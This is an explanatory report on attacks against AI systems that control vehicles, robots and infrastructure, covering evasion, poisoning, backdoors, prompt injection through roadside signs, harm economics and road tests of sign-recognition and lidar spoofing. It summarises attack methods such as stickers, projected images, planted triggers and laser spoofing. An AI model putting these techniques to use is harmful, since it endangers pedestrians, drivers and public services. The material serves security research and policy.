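# How attacks on AI systems can harm people, infrastructure and property, and how the law responds

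## What an attack on an AI system is and who can be hurt by it

An attack on an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or AI attack, is a deliberate act that makes the system behave as the attacker wants, against the interests of its owner or of other people. Most AI systems today use machine learning, in which a computer extracts patterns from a large set of examples, stores them in a file called a model, and applies the model to new cases. The model in a driverless car, for instance, may have learned from thousands of photographs which colours and shapes indicate a stop sign. A wrong answer does little harm when a model only recommends films, but it can make equipment move or stop when the model steers a truck, controls a robot arm or helps to run a waterworks. The people this puts at risk often have no connection with the system's owner.

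In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 report for policymakers published by Harvard's Belfer Center, Marcus Comiter observed that physical objects can now be used to carry out cyberattacks. For example, someone could put a few pieces of tape on a stop sign and make a self-driving car mistake it for a green light, without breaking into the car and perhaps without using a computer. Comiter traced this weakness to the way models learn from examples. The training data may show stop signs in many conditions, but there are more ways to deface a sign than any training set can cover. A model can therefore fail under attack even if careful engineers built it from clean data.

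That makes the weakness harder to repair than an ordinary software bug, which usually comes from somebody's mistake. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, reported on a workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials. They noted that engineers may have to retrain a model to fix it, which is expensive and may make it worse at its normal job, and that sometimes no fix is feasible. They therefore expected owners to be more likely to keep running systems with known weaknesses.

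Comiter defined an AI attack as purposeful manipulation meant to make the system malfunction. Purpose is the most important part of this definition. "Malfunction" fits some cases badly, since a system that follows a stranger's order may be working as designed. But purpose can be hard to judge too. Musser and colleagues note that sunglasses make it harder for a face recognition system to identify the wearer, though hardly anyone would call wearing them an attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, lists a man who wore wigs as a real-world case. According to US prosecutors, he used them to get fake driving licences past an online identity check as part of a 2.5 million dollar benefit fraud. Sunglasses and wigs both change what a camera sees, but the man in the wigs wanted the system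 to give a false answer.

### Five ways to attack

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model so that the model makes a mistake. The usual example is tape on a stop sign, and researchers have tried the attack with stickers on real signs. Vassilev and colleagues list stop signs that models misread as speed-limit signs among the well-known cases. In Comiter's version, the model mistakes the stop sign for a green light. Either mistake would give the car no reason to stop.

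The attacker does not need inside knowledge for this, though it helps. Someone with a copy of the model can calculate which small change will fool it. Someone without a copy can send the model test inputs and watch the answers. Vassilev and colleagues say that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 tries, but that figure comes from research on models that answer queries, and a moving truck in the rain is harder to attack. An attacker can also build an imitation of the model and work on that, because a change that fools one model often fools another.

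Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning. The attacker tampers with the training data, or with the model itself, so that the model learns the wrong behaviour. Comiter imagines a face recognition lock that should admit Alice and refuse Bob. An attacker adds pictures of Bob labelled "Alice" to the training data, and the finished lock opens for Bob. Training sets can hold millions of items, many of them from public sources, so the owner is unlikely to find the bad ones by eye.

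A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Poisoning is the usual way to plant one. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a research attack, TrojanRobot, which plants a backdoor during the training of a model that controls a robot. A physical pattern in the robot's view then triggers the bad behaviour. Without the trigger the robot works normally, so it would probably pass its owner's tests. A backdoor attack takes extra effort because the attacker usually has to control both the training data and, later, what the machine sees.

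Prompt injection is text or another signal in a model's input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. It became a danger to machines when engineers began to let language models plan the machines' actions. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots and vehicles that run on AI, traces the weakness to the lack of strict isolation between the system's own rules and input from users or surroundings. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a hypothetical police drone. An officer sends the drone after a getaway car, somebody on the ground holds up a sign with different orders, and the drone gives up the chase. The team tested readable signs against drone and driving software and a real robotic vehicle. The attacker doesn't need to touch the vehicle or break into its computer.

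An attacker can use a sign for either evasion or prompt injection. In an evasion attack the model misreads the sign, whereas in a prompt injection it reads the words correctly but treats them as an order from someone entitled to give it.

The oldest method of attack requires no knowledge of machine learning. An intruder breaks into the computer that runs the model and sends the machine false commands. The intruder can also alter or replace the model because, as Comiter points out, a trained model is a file like any other. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the computing platform to the traditional taxonomies of cybersecurity. That is reasonable in a catalogue of what can go wrong with machine learning, but an account of who gets hurt would be incomplete without these attacks. Musser and colleagues define an AI system to include the sensors, software, rules and hardware around the model.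 Under that definition, an intruder who takes over a driverless truck's computer and redirects the truck has carried out an AI attack, even if the model made no mistake.

Attackers can combine these methods. For example, they may use ordinary hacking to steal a model just so they can take their time working out which sticker will fool it.

### AI as a weapon, and AI that fails by itself

In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) divided AI-related dangers to critical infrastructure into three groups, according to the trade news site SecurityWeek: attacks that use AI, attacks that target AI systems, and failures in the design or implementation of AI. A criminal who has a language model write fraudulent emails belongs in the first group. The AI does what its user wants, and the victim may not own any AI. The groups overlap when someone seizes another person's driverless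 car and drives it into a crowd, because the car is both target and weapon. This still counts as an attack on an AI system, because the attacker had to make somebody else's system act against its owner's interests.

Failures without an attacker are harder to distinguish from attacks, because the damage can look the same. An Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian whom its software had failed to recognise. No one had tampered with the car, but Comiter argued that it failed exactly as it would have in an attack. The crash supports part of his case, because it shows that an error in a car's perception can kill someone. It does not show whether an attacker could cause such an error at a chosen place and time.

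A model's gradual loss of accuracy can also cause harm without any attack. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other security agencies from seven countries, warns that a model in a plant can become less accurate as conditions move away from its training data. A change in the production process may be enough to cause this. Investigators may struggle to tell such a decline from sabotage, since nobody can fully follow how a large model produces its answers. An injured person suffers the same harm either way, but the distinction determines whether there is a culprit to look for.

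### From the altered sign to the damage

An attack on an AI system causes harm in five steps: the attacker's entry, a wrong output, an action by the machine, a physical effect, and a loss to somebody. In a hypothetical case, a freight company runs a driverless truck through a town, and somebody alters a stop sign on a shopping street (the entry). The truck's vision model classifies it as a speed-limit sign (the wrong output), so the truck keeps its speed into the junction (the action). It hits a pedestrian, runs into a shop and knocks over the roadside cabinet that controls the traffic signals, and these physical effects cause the losses.

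The attack can fail at any step in the chain. The model may read the altered sign correctly. It may misread the sign, but the truck may stop anyway because its map shows a junction there or because a car ahead has braked. The truck may also drive through the junction without stopping when the junction is empty. An attack achieves system-level success, the third of the five steps, when it changes what the whole machine does and not only what one model outputs.

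Suppose, using invented numbers, that the altered sign causes the model to err nine times in ten, the truck acts on the error in half of those cases, and somebody is in its path one time in ten. Then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045, so fewer than one passage in twenty hurts anyone, although a test of the model alone would show a 90 per cent success rate for the attack. But the sign stays up, and if twenty trucks pass it independently, the chance that at least one of them hurts somebody is 1 − 0.955²⁰, or about 60 per cent. Independence is a doubtful assumption, since identical trucks will tend to fail in the same light and from the same angle, but the risk still grows as more trucks pass.

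The multiplication also makes the steps look simpler than they are. Ma and colleagues stress that the same action can be harmless in one physical state and dangerous in another. A hard stop is harmless on an empty dry road, but on ice with a motorcyclist behind, it may kill. They add that small errors can grow as they pass from perception to decision to movement, partly because modules rarely pass on how uncertain their outputs are. The machine then acts when it should slow down and look again. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes the same path from a misclassified object through flawed reasoning and an unsafe plan to a dangerous action. The size of the first error is therefore a poor guide to the size of the damage. But errors don't always grow, because other sensors, speed limits in the control software and luck can limit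 them. Only tests of whole machines can show which effect is stronger.

Prompt injection and takeover follow the same five steps with small changes. In prompt injection, the wrong output is a bad decision instead of a misread object. In a takeover, an intruder who sends commands directly to the brakes or steering supplies the wrong output, and the model may play no part. In a public service, the harmful effect may be something that fails to happen, such as water not reaching taps because an attack has stopped the pumps. CISA mentions dams, wastewater treatment and vehicle traffic control among the systems that can harm people or property.

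### Owner's loss and third-party harm

An attack on an AI system can cause owner's loss, which is damage to the system's owner or operator, and third-party harm, which is injury, property damage or loss of service that anyone else suffers. MITRE's *External Harms*, an entry in the US research organisation's catalogue of attacks on AI, separates harm to the organisation, to its users and to the general public. Users count as third parties in this report because a passenger in a driverless taxi or a household that depends on a water company has no more control over the AI than a passer-by does.

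Some attacks harm both a system's operator and the people who depend on it. When a waterworks stops, the company loses revenue and its customers lose their water. An operator listing its risks can easily record both losses as one item, lost availability, which hides the fact that they fall on two different groups.

The losses in the truck case divide as follows. The figures are invented, and the freight company owns both the truck and its cargo.

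| Who suffers | Damage | Euros | Kind of damage |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Pedestrian | Injury | 900,000 | Third-party harm |
| Shopkeeper | Shop and stock | 400,000 | Third-party harm |
| Town | Traffic-signal cabinet | 50,000 | Third-party harm |
| Neighbouring businesses | Lost trade | 450,000 | Third-party harm |
| Freight company | Truck and cargo | 200,000 | Owner's loss |
| **Total** | | **2,000,000** | |

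Third-party harm comes to 1,800,000 euros, or 90 per cent of the total. The neighbours' lost trade is the item most open to argument, because the truck did not touch their premises. They lost customers because they lost the use of a working road when the police closed the street and the signals were dead. Without that item, third-party harm is 1,350,000 euros out of 1,550,000, which is still 87 per cent. These percentages are not evidence about real attacks, since the figures are invented and others would give different shares.

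The harm would be the same if the attacker had used a backdoor or broken into the truck's computer, as long as the truck did the same thing. The losses described here are also only the initial ones, before any compensation. The pedestrian may sue the freight company, an insurer may pay the shopkeeper, and a court may order the attacker, if anyone finds him, to pay for everything. These steps could shift the financial cost to someone else, but the pedestrian would still have been injured.

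## Why most of the damage can fall on people other than the AI's owner

The 90 per cent in the truck case comes from invented figures, but there are general reasons to expect people other than the owner to bear much of the damage. The harm happens around the machine, where other people live and work. Owners mainly consider their own losses when deciding how much protection to buy. When many machines share a flaw, they can hurt more people at once than the owner could compensate. Each of these reasons depends on assumptions that sometimes fail.

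### From a wrong output to an unsafe state

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, a study of attacks on AI-controlled robots, write the attacker's task as a formula:

minimise ‖θ‖ subject to Φ(f(X + θ)) ∉ S_safe

X is what the robot's sensors pick up, such as a camera image. θ is the change the attacker makes to that input, and ‖θ‖ is the size of the change. The function f is the model that turns sensor input into an action, so f(X + θ) is the robot's action after the tampering. Φ gives the state of the world after the robot acts, including the positions of people, objects and the robot. S_safe is the set of all safe states, and ∉ means "is not in". The attacker looks for the smallest change to the input that leaves the world in an unsafe state, because people are less likely to notice a small change.

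A wrong answer is enough for an attack on an ordinary image classifier to succeed, but not under this formula. Huang and colleagues point out that a robot can stall or fail at its task without endangering anyone, and can break a safety rule and still finish the job. The formula also takes into account the resulting state, not just the action. This matters because actions that are safe individually can add up to a dangerous sequence, as Ma and colleagues note.

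Whether leaving the safe set, S_safe, endangers outsiders depends on what the set contains. Huang and colleagues take their limits from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people. A robot holding a dangerous tool must keep its distance from humans, the arm and the objects it moves must stay below a speed limit, and the robot must not touch forbidden objects. A collision with a wall breaks the last rule but may damage only the robot, which is the owner's loss. To measure third-party harm alone, researchers would have to define the safe set by what happens to outsiders. Even then, leaving the set would mean danger and not necessarily injury, since a knife can come too close to someone's hand without cutting it.

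The multiplication in the stop-sign example has this general form:

P(harm) = P(attack reaches the machine) × P(wrong output, given that it does) × P(unsafe state, given the wrong output) × P(loss, given the unsafe state)

The chance of harm is the product of several factors, so one low factor can make it small. When Huang and colleagues had full access to a robot's model, their attack broke a safety rule in half of the runs. When they prepared the attack on an imitation of the model, it succeeded in only a tenth. If the other factors stayed the same, that drop would cut the chance of harm to a fifth of what it was.

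But the attacker can also raise the factors. The altered stop sign led to harm in 4.5 per cent of passages when somebody was in the truck's path one time in ten. If the attacker picks a street outside a school at closing time, somebody may be in the way half the time, and the chance of harm rises to 22.5 per cent. Random faults aren't timed this way, so accident statistics may understate the harm a deliberate attack can do. The argument holds only if the machine works among other people. The same attack on a robot in an empty warehouse would mostly damage the owner's goods.

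### What the owner saves and what everyone saves

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the median respondent rated AI users as highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems. One participant objected that the exposed parties are the developers and the companies that deploy the systems. Both views can be right, because the company's system is open to attack but much of the harm may fall on people outside the company. The company, however, decides how well to protect the system.

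Suppose the freight company can buy a protective measure, such as a second sensor that checks the camera, for 5,000 euros a year. It cuts the yearly risk of a successful attack from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. A successful attack is one that gets through the whole chain and causes the 2,000,000 euros of damage in the truck case. All these figures are invented.

| Who benefits | Loss in an attack (euros) | Expected saving per year (euros) |
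|---|---:|---:|
| Freight company | 200,000 | 0.008 × 200,000 = 1,600 |
| Everyone else | 1,800,000 | 0.008 × 1,800,000 = 14,400 |
| **Total** | **2,000,000** | **16,000** |

Across everyone affected, the measure is worth 11,000 euros a year more than it costs, but buying it would leave the company 3,400 euros worse off. A company that looks only at its own losses will not buy it, even if it has estimated the risk perfectly.

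In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) gives a general economic model of this gap. If p is the probability of a breach and L is the firm's loss from it, the expected damage to society is (1 + e) × p × L, where e is the outsiders' loss for each euro the firm loses. In the truck case, e is 9. Choi shows that a firm that ignores e may use more AI than is best for society, as well as protect it too little.

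The result depends heavily on e. Choi's examples range from 0.3 for retail to 1.5 for healthcare, but these are illustrative values, not measurements. At 1.5, the truck measure would save everyone a total of only 4,000 euros a year, and the company would be right not to buy it. The measure is worthwhile for society only when e exceeds about 2.1. The case for more protection is therefore strongest for machines that can do far more damage to their surroundings than to themselves.

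### Reputation, insurers and regulators

Companies have some reason to take outsiders' losses into account, because customers leave after a bad accident, insurers raise premiums and regulators step in. These pressures can make the measure worthwhile even if the freight company doesn't bear all of those losses. If it bears a share s of them, the measure pays for itself when 0.008 × (200,000 + s × 1,800,000) exceeds 5,000, which requires s to be above roughly 24 per cent.

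Concern for reputation may not give firms enough reason to protect strangers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews the economic literature on accidents and concludes that market forces protect a firm's customers better than they protect strangers. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in the subject, but this part of the argument is easy to check against examples. A passenger who has read about crashes can take another firm's driverless taxi, but a pedestrian can't choose which trucks drive past, and a household usually can't change its water company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that incentives weaken when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The neighbours' lost trade, for example, is spread over many small businesses.

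Insurers could do more to encourage precautions. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017) quotes the US Department of Homeland Security's hope that insurance would reduce successful attacks by tying coverage and premiums to a firm's precautions. But an insurer gains only from preventing losses that it would have to pay. If the policy covers only the truck and its cargo, the measure justifies a discount of at most 1,600 euros. If it also covers everything the company might owe to outsiders, the discount could approach 16,000 euros, provided that the law makes the company liable for a stranger's attack.

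Bankruptcy further weakens a firm's incentive to take care, because the firm can't lose more than it has. Trout cites studies of environmental damage in which firms took less care for this reason, and evidence that compulsory insurance can help. But owners who fear that an accident will destroy an otherwise profitable business may spend more on safety than society would want.

A regulator can avoid these calculations by requiring the measure, but then has to know which measures are worth their cost. The effects of weak rules are harder to judge. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes an earlier economic model in which weak safety regulation backfires, but this does not happen in the paper's own model, which includes competition and bargaining between companies. Policymakers should probably not rely on either result without knowing which assumptions fit their industry.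 Brookings' *Interdependent Security*, a think-tank paper on protection against terrorism, recommends combining regulation, insurance and third-party inspections.

### When one owner's protection depends on another's

Owners can also fail to protect each other. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, study two airlines that exchange luggage. Each can screen the bags it checks in, but not the bags it receives from the other. In their numerical example, an airline without screening has a 10 per cent chance of a loss of 1,000 from its own bags. An unprotected partner adds a 20 per cent chance of the same loss. Screening costs 95. The expected costs to one airline are:

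| | Partner screens | Partner does not screen |
|---|---:|---:|
| Airline screens | 95 | 95 + 200 = 295 |
| Airline does not screen | 100 | 100 + 0.9 × 200 = 280 |

The factor 0.9 is the chance that a bomb in one of the airline's own bags has not already destroyed the plane, since only then does a bomb in a transferred bag matter. Screening saves an airline 5 if its partner screens and costs it an extra 15 if the partner doesn't. Both airlines may therefore screen, at a cost of 95 each, or both may refuse, at a cost of 280 each. Each outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither airline gains by changing its choice alone.

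The problem is worse in computer networks, because one unprotected machine can let an intruder into all the others. With the same probabilities and ten computers, nine of them unprotected, protecting the tenth is worth only 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.8⁹, or about 13. That value falls towards zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. This seems to describe robots from several firms on one hospital network fairly well, but it fits trucks poorly if they share only the road.

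The airline model covers only potential victims who can buy protection themselves. It leaves out people such as pedestrians near a driverless truck, who depend entirely on the protection its owner buys. The problem of interdependence therefore adds to the gap in the truck calculation.

Some remedies cost little compared with the losses. In the airline example, a tax of slightly more than 15 on airlines that don't screen would make screening the better choice whatever the partner does. Heal and Kunreuther also show that a small coalition of firms can sometimes lead all the others to invest. Ordinary insurance helps less, because an insurer that pays only for its own client's losses has no reason to reward the client for protecting others, though an insurer covering every firm would.

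Protecting one target can also shift an attack to another. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of a house with a sign saying it has a burglar alarm, which sends the burglar to the neighbours. If attackers see that the freight company has fitted better sensors and attack another company's trucks instead, society saves less than the 16,000 euros in the truck calculation.

### One flaw in many machines

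So far the losses have come from one truck at a time. A shared flaw is a weakness present in many machines, so they can fail together. Suppose two fleets have 1,000 vehicles each. In fleet A, each vehicle has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year, independently of the rest. In fleet B, there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that an attacker uses a shared flaw to make all the vehicles fail.

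| | Fleet A: independent failures | Fleet B: shared flaw |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected failures per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 36.8% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

The averages are the same, but fleet B's record will look better in almost every year. An owner who judges safety by past accidents could easily prefer fleet B.

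Real fleets lie between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two vehicles, n the number of vehicles and p the chance that one fails, the variance of the number of failures is n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]. The standard deviation is about 1 when ρ is zero and about 32 when ρ is 1. A correlation of just 0.01 raises it to 3.3, because the correlation applies to every pair of vehicles and a large fleet has many pairs.

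Correlation also weakens the owner's incentive to prevent failures. Suppose each failure costs outsiders 1.8 million euros, and the company is legally liable for all of it but has only 50 million euros. If failures are independent, the company can expect to pay about 1.8 million euros a year. With the shared flaw, it pays 50 million euros and goes bankrupt once in a thousand years on average, which works out to 50,000 euros a year. The victims of that disaster would receive less than three cents for each euro they lost.

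Machines that get their models from the same source are likely to share flaws. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and vehicles, describes a cloud layer that connects a whole fleet to shared models and software updates. Buying from several suppliers may not help. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) explains that insurers using AI can't protect themselves against errors in a model by using different vendors that all build on it. Backups can have the same problem. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), AI agents built on one model can all fail on the same input, and their agreement then makes the wrong answer look reliable.

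No single company can easily see the danger of a whole sector depending on a few AI models. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which deals with British finance, argues that this can happen even when each firm makes a reasonable choice of supplier. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reports a broker's view that insurers may be able to absorb one client's large loss but can't easily price the losses that many clients would suffer at once if an AI provider failed.

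Machines that share a flaw will not necessarily all fail, though, because the attack still has to reach each one. A sticker affects only the trucks that pass it, while a poisoned update could affect the whole fleet overnight. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), the risk is lower because providers maintain several families of models with different weaknesses and patch their systems quickly. Sharing a model can even help if defenders find the flaw first, because one repair can protect everyone who installs it.

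### How one service brings down another

Losses can also spread between machines that share no flaw. Water pumps need electricity, and power grid operators need data lines to control the grid. A cable and a water pipe may run under the same street, where one accident can cut both. When a road closes, its traffic moves to other roads and may block an ambulance. *Who's To Protect Cyberspace?* quotes Tom Ridge, a former head of US homeland security, as saying that just about all physical infrastructure was interdependent with the internet.

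Some of these dependencies form loops. A power cut eventually drains the batteries of mobile phone masts. Repair crews then find it harder to coordinate, so the power stays off for longer and more masts stop working. An attack on the AI that helps to balance a grid could therefore cause damage in places that use no AI.

The owner of an attacked system can bear a smaller share of the damage when each failure causes more failures elsewhere. Suppose every failed service brings down R others on average, and each of those brings down R more, and so on. The expected number of failures, including the first, is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1 / (1 − R) as long as R is below 1. That is two failures when R = 0.5 and ten when R = 0.9. If each service has a different owner and each failure costs the same, the owner of the attacked system bears 1 − R of the total, which is 10 per cent at R = 0.9, as in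 the truck case. If R reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and the failures stop only when there are no more services to affect or a reserve stops them.

Even within one city, R depends on how long the first failure lasts, because hospitals have generators and waterworks have tanks. A one-hour power cut may not spread beyond the grid, but a three-day cut may empty the tanks. Simulations of real networks can account for this better than the formula. A shared flaw makes reserves less dependable because it can disable a service and its backup together. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* expected cascades to become more likely as companies connect AI systems that nobody fully understands and give them wider permissions. The risk will depend largely on whether operators can still disconnect these systems and run the equipment by hand.

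## Experiments on driving systems: research models and cars on sale

The damage in the truck case, and any cascade that follows, depends on whether an attack can make a vehicle do something dangerous. The 4.5 per cent chance of harm at the altered stop sign came from invented figures, but since 2017 researchers have measured some of the real ones, first on their own image models and later on cars on sale to the public. Their results range from complete success to almost complete failure, largely because some teams tested more of the vehicle than others.

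### Stickers on a stop sign

Much of the worry about altered road signs goes back to an experiment in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a model read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They had built the model themselves and used their knowledge of its inner workings to design the stickers. The model could tell 17 common American signs apart and correctly classified 91 per cent of its test images.

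The researchers first photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away. One sticker design produced the false speed limit every time, and another, which looked like graffiti lettering, did so two times in three. The team then mounted a smartphone on a car and filmed the sign while driving towards it at up to 20 mph (32 km/h), from about 250 feet (76 metres) away until they passed it. With the first design, the model gave the false speed limit in 84.8 per cent of the sampled frames. A second model, trained mostly on German signs, made the intended mistake in 80 per cent of the stationary tests and 87.5 per cent of the frames from the moving car.

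The experiment does not fully support the team's inference that an attack which passes both tests would probably work in the conditions cars commonly meet. The researchers cut the sign out of each picture by hand, so the model never had to find it. When they cropped the pictures more roughly, the false speed limit appeared only 70 per cent of the time, although the first model still failed to recognise a stop sign in 90 per cent of cases. A person drove the car, so the model's answers did not control it.

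The main objection is in the title of a 2017 reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. A classifier only names whatever is in a cropped picture, but a car needs a detector, which searches the whole scene for signs. Eykholt and colleagues reported that an improved version of their method could fool detectors as well. This result weakened the objection but did not show what would happen in a car whose software the attacker had never seen.

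### Four cars on sale

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested that on four recent car models. The four were among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but the team doesn't say which. They borrowed or rented the cars and had no access to their software, so they prepared each attack on a public AI model and checked whether it also worked on the car, as a real attacker probably would.

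Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, and prepared each on two public models, making six versions in all. None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks with the inventors' advice. Of the four cars, one recognises only stop signs, one recognises stop signs and speed limits, and two recognise only speed limits. That makes five pairings of car and sign, and 30 combinations with the six versions. The team tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph (8 km/h), on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

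| Attack | Success on unfamiliar research models, from the original papers | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sticker method (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Second method (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Third method (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| **Average or total** | **51.6%** | **2 of 30 (6.67%)** |

The attack that worked best on research models failed on every car tested, although its inventors had reported success on one unnamed vehicle. Two of the 30 combinations hid the stop sign, both from the same car and in all three runs. The other 28 had no effect.

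Most of the cars resisted every attack, but one missed the stop sign every time with two of the six versions, so the 6.67 per cent figure is not the chance that any given car will miss an altered sign. If other cars of that model run the same software, they share the flaw, and a single sticker design could hide stop signs from all of them. The researchers reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

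Three runs are weak evidence about any one combination. An attack that works 63 per cent of the time would still fail all three runs about one time in twenty. The low overall rate is more reliable because it comes from 90 drives, but it is less clear how far it applies to other cars. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. That estimate includes all sales of five brands, but the team tested only one model from each of four brands.

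The test also measured only whether the car displayed a sign on its dashboard, not whether it braked. This is stronger evidence than a model's output alone, but it doesn't show that the attack succeeded at the system level. A driver who sees the sign through the windscreen will stop anyway, even if the dashboard doesn't show it.

### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Part of the difference between laboratory and road results may come from how the cars store signs they have detected. Wang and colleagues placed a sign in view of a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. These cars store a sign with its location and delete it only after passing that location, whereas ordinary tracking software typically keeps an object for no more than three seconds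 after it stops detecting it.

This makes life harder for an attacker who wants to hide a sign. The car has many chances to recognise it on the way, and a single one is enough to store it. Someone who wants to fake a sign has the opposite task, since a single false recognition is enough. Suppose the approach consists of n separate moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others. Then the chances of overall success are:

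- hiding a sign: pⁿ
- faking a sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.9 and n = 10, the attacker hides the sign with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The chance of faking one is 1 − 0.1¹⁰, which is practically certain. The contrast grows when the attack is weaker:

| Success at each moment | Hiding over ten moments | Faking over ten moments |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 35% | More than 99.99% |
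| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | Practically 0% | 65% |

Earlier papers usually reported the average success per frame, which corresponds roughly to the left-hand column and can overstate or understate an attack's chance of success. The ten moments are also less independent in practice than in the formula, because the light and the stickers barely change during one approach. An attack that fails at one moment is therefore likely to fail at the next. If all ten moments always succeeded or failed together, hiding and faking would both have a 90 per cent chance of success in the first row. Real cases should lie between that figure and the formula's results.

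Wang and colleagues use a version of the formula in which p can change with distance. When they remeasured the hiding attacks on unfamiliar research models, the average success rate was 39.1 per cent by the old method and 12.6 per cent once they allowed for memory, which is much closer to what they saw on the cars. For one attack method that can both hide and fake signs, they calculated success rates of 12.4 per cent for hiding and 64.2 per cent for faking.

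In their model, the number of moments is the distance at which the car can recognise the sign, divided by the car's speed and by the time it needs to store the sign. If the distance is 50 metres and the time is one second, a car has about 22 moments at 5 mph but only about three at 35 mph. An attack with p = 0.9 would keep the sign hidden on 9 per cent of approaches at 5 mph and 71 per cent at 35 mph. The slow drives on the car park roof may therefore have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road.

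Memory can't explain all the results, because the one car that lacked it also resisted all six attacks, and the car that missed the stop signs had it. Differences between the cars' recognition models must matter too, but the manufacturers keep those models secret.

### Signs that only the car can see

If faking a sign is easier, attackers have reason to prefer it, and the newest sign experiments concentrate on it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make posters 60 centimetres square that look like street art to people but that a detector identifies as traffic signs. In a survey of 121 people, 21 per cent thought the team's images contained a real sign, compared with 90 per cent for a genuine sign. An attacker could hang such a poster on a billboard or the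 back of a van without touching a road sign.

The researchers drove two commercially available cars past the posters, ten times for each set-up. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false warning of children crossing in 97 per cent of the runs. As in the earlier study, the result was only an image on a screen, so the researchers used a simulator with complete driving software to test whether a vehicle would act on a false sign. A false stop sign made the simulated car stop in all ten runs.

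Three older fakes never stopped the simulated car. At least one of them fooled the detector only from about 15 metres, too late to affect the driving decision. So a single false recognition may be enough to make a sign appear on the dashboard, but a fake meant to stop a car has to work from far enough away.

Hiding a stop sign from a car endangers people crossing the junction, while faking a sign that makes the car brake endangers the driver behind. Ma, Wang and colleagues mention rear-end collisions as the main danger of a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway, but they did not test this scenario with other traffic.

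False images have, however, changed how ordinary cars drive. EV Design & Manufacturing's *Low tech chaos* describes earlier experiments in which Israeli researchers projected pictures onto roads and trees. False speed limits made some cars accelerate, images of people made some brake suddenly, and false lane markings led a Tesla on autopilot into the oncoming lane of an empty car park. The signs with written commands that The Decoder describes use prompt injection instead.

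### Lasers against lidar

Many driverless vehicles also rely on lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and measures distance from their reflections. An attacker with a stronger laser can overwrite those reflections to hide a real object or add a fake one. For years researchers could do this only at close range. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes a trial on a car moving at about 5 km/h, with the laser 5 metres ahead and a traffic cone as the obstacle.

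For *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that finds a car's lidar with an infrared camera and keeps a laser pointed at it from up to 110 metres away. They tested it on a private road with a car travelling at up to 60 km/h and a pedestrian standing 2 metres to the side of the lane. The table gives their results at 60 km/h for two lidars. The second uses pulse fingerprinting, which means it accepts only reflections that match the timing of its own pulses. The team developed a stronger attack to get past this defence.

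| Distance to pedestrian | First lidar: attack success | First lidar: pedestrian detected without attack | Fingerprinting lidar: attack success | Fingerprinting lidar: pedestrian detected without attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |

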